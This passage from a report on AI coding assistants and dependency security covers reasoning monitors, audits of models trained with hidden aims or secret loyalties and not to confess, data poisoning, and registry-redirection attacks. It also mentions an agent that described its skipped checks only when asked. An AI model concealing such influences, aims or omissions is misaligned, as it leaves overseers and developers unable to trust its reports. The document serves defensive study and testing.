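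The monitor did much worse with everyday choices between two options, such as which flight to book. It detected 16% of the changes, and only 5% when the system prompt told the models to focus on practical factors, so the high figure for libraries may not apply to other kinds of choice. The monitor was also told which remark to look for, which a tester investigating an unexplained preference wouldn't know. For the Claude models, it had only a summary of the reasoning, because Anthropic doesn't provide the full text.

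Whether a model's reasoning reveals an influence also depends on where the influence came from. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. When a model's answer followed a preference, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned deciding to follow it. All 15 models mentioned this less often when the information came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Coding agents also read web pages and project files through tools, so their reasoning may be less informative about these sources, which are the ones a tester most wants to check. However, the preferences in this study concerned matters such as politics and ethics, not products.

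Gema and colleagues also calculate how often a model follows a preference without saying so:

silent influence = share of answers that follow it × (1 − share of those that say so)

If half of all answers follow the preference and 40% of those mention it, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the preference without mentioning it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce the gap between the two sources.

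Asking the assistant afterwards may not reveal what influenced it. One agent in Bagmar and Saraf's tests installed a misspelled package without comment and described the checks it had skipped only when someone asked. A stated reason is useful when it names a file that the tester can remove. A Skill may have influenced the assistant even if the assistant doesn't mention it.

### Auditing a model for a hidden aim

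If the vendor's share stays high after the tester removes every external source, the model may have learned the preference in training. Researchers have practised finding such preferences by training models to have a hidden aim and asking others to discover it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train it, and three of four human teams discovered this aim.

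*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a larger scale, with 56 models and an AI agent as the investigator. The researchers trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting itself or favouring one country's interests, and then trained it not to confess. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue.

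Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The easiest had learned from documents describing the behaviour, while the hardest had learned from examples of it and then been trained more strongly not to confess. Self-promotion was among the easier behaviours to find because it appeared in ordinary answers. Some tools created false leads. One meant to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and success fell to 22.3%. Because every model had a hidden behaviour and wrong guesses carried no penalty, these figures don't show how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none.

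In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small Qwen models to favour a particular politician, but only in narrow circumstances, and included untrained models for comparison. They tried five standard ways of getting a model to reveal this preference. None worked until the auditor knew which politician to ask about, and even then the best detection rate was 17%. After the researchers checked the results by hand, there were no false alarms on the untrained models.

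A separate automated audit, in which the auditor knew both the politician and the circumstances, had a problem with false alarms. The trained models showed the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations, but the smallest untrained model gave similar-looking answers in 70%. Comparing the politician with others helped in another test of one trained model, where the auditor got the behaviour in 18% of attempts for the right politician and in 4% to 8% for four alternatives. A tester who suspects a preference for one email service should likewise ask the same questions about equally suitable competitors.

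That comparison requires many more conversations when there is no suspected vendor. Checking 50 vendors in 20 kinds of project, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations. But a preference for a vendor may also appear in ordinary requests. A tester could then detect it by counting how often the assistant picks each vendor, though explaining the preference would be harder.

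### Why influence in a model is harder to locate

A tester can read a Skill, delete a line suspected of steering and run the agent again. A preference in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, is harder to test because there is no such line to delete. Many training examples may have contributed to the preference, and the weights that produce it may also affect other behaviour. The cleanest test would be to retrain the model without the suspected data, but normally only its maker could do this, and at great expense.

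Checking the training data can be more effective than questioning the finished model. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate samples of their training data for anything concerning. Five of the seven samples with the highest rating were poisoned ones when 12.5% of the data was poisoned, and one of three was when the share was 3.125%. But their poisoned examples encouraged extreme acts, so they were easier to recognise than an accurate tutorial for an email service would be.

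Outsiders usually can't run even that check on a commercial model. They can't see which documents the maker used or how it rated answers during tuning, and they may not see the full system prompt or the rules that rank search results. Salvi and colleagues also note that auditing is difficult without access to a system's objectives and logs. If a model is open and its maker publishes a copy after each training stage, an outsider can at least find the stage at which a preference appears, as Parikh did with consumer brands. With a closed assistant, a tester can show that it favours a vendor and rule out the sources that can be switched off, but can't tell whether the remaining preference comes from deliberate training, ordinary web text or instructions on the maker's servers.

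## Checking a choice before it enters a project

Testing for steering can take hundreds of runs, but a developer usually has to decide about one proposed dependency the same day. That dependency may be unsafe because it contains malware or a known security flaw, or it may be safe but a poor fit, recommended because the choice benefits someone else. These problems need different checks, because a malware scanner won't flag a legitimate email service that costs twice as much as its competitors, and a price comparison won't reveal that the cheapest service's latest release steals passwords.

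### Assistants rarely check where software comes from

Software projects can publish evidence of where a release came from. A signed release has a cryptographic signature that anyone with the project's public key can verify. A build attestation is a signed statement of which source code and build system produced the release. A project can also publish a file naming its official channels, or a software bill of materials, which lists the release's components.

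In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) tested whether assistants use this evidence. Shan preregistered the study and ran 1,920 trials on six research software projects, three for supercomputing and three for quantum computing. In each trial, an assistant received a copy of one project and a request to install it. Most copies contained one or all four kinds of evidence. Some had a signature or attestation from the wrong identity, as a forged release might.

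In all but 9 trials (0.5%), the assistants decided whether to install without opening any of this evidence. They never ran a command to verify it, so they could not tell a valid signature from a forged one. Shan took these results from logs of the files opened and commands run, rather than from the assistants' own reports.

More expensive models did no better. All nine cases came from Claude Sonnet 5, which cost about $0.10 per trial. In a smaller additional test, Claude Fable 5, which cost about $1.00 per trial, opened nothing in 50 trials. That test used only copies with all four kinds of evidence or none, and Sonnet 5 also opened nothing in its 108 trials with those copies. With so few trials, Fable 5's true rate could be as high as 7%, but even then most installations would go unchecked.

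Requiring approval for each command didn't make assistants open evidence more often either. They did so in 3 of 960 trials with an approval step and in 6 of 960 without one. A script granted every request, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a person reads the requests and refuses some.

Assistants may be more careful in ordinary work than in these trials, where the user had asked for a specific project, its files were already on the computer, and there was no internet connection. An assistant might look more closely at an unfamiliar package from a public registry, but a team can't rely on that.

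### What security instructions recover

Bagmar and Saraf, whose altered setup files fooled most agents, also tested whether instructions would make agents more careful. They gave three OpenAI models in Codex CLI one project with an extra registry hidden in its requirements file and a second that specified a package version with a known flaw. Each figure in the table comes from 15 runs.

| Instruction added to the request | Caught the hidden registry | Caught the flawed version |
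|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Be careful about security | 33% | 0% |
| Verify package names and sources | 87% | 0% |
| Flag any source other than PyPI | 93% | 0% |

In the main tests, the same models had caught the hidden registry in 9 of 30 runs without any instruction, so the general reminder may have had no effect. The two more specific instructions clearly helped the models catch the registry but not the flawed version, which the instructions didn't mention. When Bagmar and Saraf told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check versions against known flaws, it caught a flawed version of one package in all 10 runs, up from 2 of 10.

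A team that relies on instructions has to name each danger in advance. General instructions don't reliably prevent provider bias either. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, asking models to be fair made them replace users' chosen services more often.

Asking for a review after installation can also reveal a problem. In another test, Sonnet 4.6 installed a package from an untrusted registry in all 10 runs. When the user then asked for a quick security review, the model identified the problem every time. By then the package's code had already run, so the developer would still have to replace any passwords or keys that code could have read.

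### A fixed check before installation

A program can check every installation in the same way, whether or not the model is suspicious. Bagmar and Saraf wrote one for Claude Code in about 400 lines of Python. It reads each `pip install` command before the computer runs it, and blocks the command if any of seven checks finds a problem:

1. The package's name is suspiciously close to that of a popular package.
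2. The package doesn't exist on PyPI.
3. Its first release is less than 30 days old.
4. The command uses an untrusted registry.
5. A requirements file contains a hidden registry or a flawed version.
6. The command changes the installer's settings file.
7. The requested version has a known flaw that a later version fixes.

The program caught the attack in 10 of the 11 scenarios tested. It missed the one in which an error message recommended a package, because the package was real and only the context showed that the project didn't need it. Every model had refused that package, and the program caught the flawed versions that every agent had installed, so the program and the models' refusals work well together.

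It also wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI (0.5%), including `tomli`, whose name is one letter away from `toml`. False alarms would probably be more common in a company with its own registry, at least until someone adds that registry to the trusted list.

The 10 out of 11 figure is a best case because Bagmar and Saraf built the program to stop these attacks. The program covers only `pip install` commands, and they recommend that a production version check every package the installer is about to install. None of the seven checks would stop an established package from a legitimate vendor that had steered the assistant.

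### How package rules would have handled the TanStack attack

Teams can also restrict which packages and versions an installer accepts. A May 2026 attack on TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript packages for building web applications, shows how much protection such rules give. According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes. Installing one ran malware that stole cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and login keys.

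**Approved-package lists.** A team can allow only packages that someone has reviewed. This blocks misspelled names, invented names and unfamiliar vendors, but it would not have stopped the TanStack attack, because the malicious releases belonged to genuine packages that a team could reasonably have approved. The list also takes work to maintain, and developers have to wait for new packages to be added. Whoever writes the list can steer the team's choices, since agents in the VIBench tests almost never chose their own maker's services when the list omitted those services.

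**Version locking.** A lockfile records the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency, usually with a hash, a short fingerprint of the package's contents, so later installations get the same files. A project that had locked its TanStack versions before the attack would have kept the safe ones, but one that added TanStack during those six minutes could have locked a malicious version. Locking also keeps old flaws in place until someone updates the package. Bagmar and Saraf searched GitHub and found roughly 155,000 repositories that specified exact, vulnerable versions of 20 Python packages, although that count includes copies of the same project.

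**Waiting periods.** An installer can refuse recent releases, for example those less than a day old. An outside researcher reported the TanStack attack about 20 minutes after it began, so a one-day wait would probably have protected a team. Removing the packages took longer, because npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw most packages that others depend on. In the litellm attack, malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads in under three hours, according to figures cited by Bagmar and Saraf.

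Waiting works only if somebody finds the malware in time. TanStack admits it was lucky that the attack broke the project's tests, which attracted attention. A more careful attacker might have stayed hidden for hours longer. Waiting also delays security fixes, so a team needs a way to make exceptions for urgent updates.

A company can run a private package registry and make it the only one its installers may use. An altered README then can't send the agent to an attacker's registry, and the company can apply its approved list and waiting period in one place. But if the registry automatically copies every new public release, it will copy malicious ones too. Using a private registry alongside a public one is riskier, because the installer may choose a fake public package with the same name as a private one and a higher version number. The researcher Birsan used this weakness to get code into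 Apple, Microsoft and other companies. A private registry also needs staff to run it, and installations may stop if it fails.

**Install scripts.** The TanStack malware started from an install script in an extra dependency that npm fetched from GitHub. InfoQ (2026) reports that npm 12 no longer runs install scripts by default and also blocks dependencies fetched this way. GitHub's *Defending against dependency supply chain attacks* calls disabling these scripts the most effective defence. Disabling them would not have stopped the litellm malware, which needed no install script.

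### When the origin is genuine but the release is malicious

An attestation can reveal that someone published a release outside the project's usual build process, for example from their own computer with a stolen password. The TanStack attacker avoided this check by taking over the build process. The attacker planted files that the project's release system later reused, and these files obtained the temporary token the system uses to publish to npm. According to the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), npm accepted the malicious releases under the project's legitimate publishing identity.

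SLSA (2026), the project that maintains a standard for build security, acknowledges that the attestations on these releases were cryptographically valid. It advises users to require a specific builder and source repository instead of accepting any valid attestation. That would catch a release from an unexpected build system, but it might not have caught this attack, because the malware published the releases from inside TanStack's usual release process. SLSA's stricter level requires a build system that keeps builds from influencing each other and keeps signing credentials away from the code it builds.

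Other attacks in 2026 also produced valid records. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of one package in August, all with valid evidence of origin. In October, researchers disclosed a different weakness in the same publishing system. According to Zorz's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026), anyone who claimed an abandoned GitHub repository name could publish to more than 1,500 npm packages that still trusted it. GitHub says it has shipped fixes.

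A valid attestation is evidence of how a release was made, but not of whether its code is safe. An attacker can put a valid signature on an impostor package under their own identity. The main burden for users is specifying which builder to expect for each package, and many projects publish nothing to check. Shan examined 30 supercomputing and quantum projects and found signed releases for two, an attestation for one and a bill of materials for none.

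npm now offers staged publishing, which holds a new version until someone approves it with a second login step. This addresses a weakness that TanStack identified in its own setup, where no person had to review each release. The package's maintainers have to use it, so a team that only installs the package can't add this protection itself.

### A record of why the team chose a product

The checks described so far would all accept a genuine email service, even if a misleading Skill had recommended it. To catch that, the team has to look at the reasons for the choice. A choice record is a short file, written before the assistant installs anything, that lists those reasons.

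| Entry | Example | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements, written before the search | 50,000 receipts a month, works with Next.js | A requirement added only because one vendor meets it |
| At least two alternatives | Service B, or the team's own SMTP code | A recommendation made without a comparison |
| Price at the expected volume | $20 a month for service A, $35 for B | A free plan that the app will soon outgrow |
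| Switching cost | 40 hours to leave A, 10 to leave B | A cheap service that is expensive to leave |
| Sources read | Web pages, Skills and tool listings from the session's log | Advice that comes only from the vendor |
| Approval for a new vendor | A named person and the date | A vendor that nobody on the team considered |

Price and switching cost are easier to weigh together:

expected cost = monthly price × months + chance of leaving × hours to switch × hourly rate

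Suppose the team plans for 24 months, sees a 30% chance of leaving and values an hour of work at $80. (All these numbers are invented.) Service A costs 24 × $20 + 0.3 × 40 × $80 = $1,440. Service B costs 24 × $35 + 0.3 × 10 × $80 = $1,080, which is less overall despite its higher monthly price. The chance of leaving is a guess, but the team can calculate that A is cheaper only if that chance is below 15%.

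The assistant can draft the record, but the list of sources should come from the session's log, because the assistant may leave some out. A Skill that favours service A could influence the draft, for example by leading the assistant to compare A only with weak competitors. The team can reduce this risk by having the assistant compare products in a fresh session without the Skill, or by adding an alternative that the team has chosen itself.

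Asking for a comparison may not correct the assistant's preference. In Twist and colleagues' tests, models usually didn't use the programming languages they ranked highest, so a comparison can produce a different answer from the one the assistant would act on. But in VIBench, showing models a list of services didn't reliably reduce their bias. Neither experiment tested a written comparison of vendors against fixed requirements. The record more dependably helps by giving a person the information they need to disagree.

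A fixed format may help too, since the small model in Wang's tests chose a capable tool more often when limits appeared in separate fields. Approval should be required only for new vendors, because people who get constant requests may stop reading them. Established projects should need few approvals, since agents seldom add dependencies to them, but a new project will need more at the start.

### One dependency, from proposal to lockfile

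Suppose the assistant proposes version 3.1.0 of service B's package for the email feature. The table shows each check, in order, applied to this invented example.

| Check | What happens | Failure it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Choice record | B meets the requirements and costs less than A once the team includes switching | A safe product chosen for someone else's benefit |
| Approval | A developer agrees to open an account with B | An agent committing the team to a vendor nobody considered |
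| Name | The name matches B's official documentation, so the team adds it to the approved list | A misspelled, invented or impostor package |
| Registry | The project's settings name an unfamiliar registry, and the developer removes it | A fake package with the right name |
| Waiting period | Version 3.1.0 is two hours old, so the team takes 3.0.4 from last month | A malicious release that others discover quickly |
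| Known flaws | A vulnerability database lists none for 3.0.4 | An old version with a published flaw |
| Origin record | The attestation names the expected repository and builder | A release published outside the usual build process |
| Installation | The installer runs with scripts off, on a machine without login keys | Theft by malware during installation |
| Lockfile | The project records version 3.0.4 and its hash | A different release entering the project unnoticed |

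The first two checks need a person's judgement, while software can do most of the checking in the others. The installer should also apply the technical checks to indirect dependencies, since the PromptMink attackers hid their malware in packages that the visible ones depended on. The technical checks have to run again at each upgrade, but the team needs to revisit the choice record only when its requirements, the price or the vendor's terms change.
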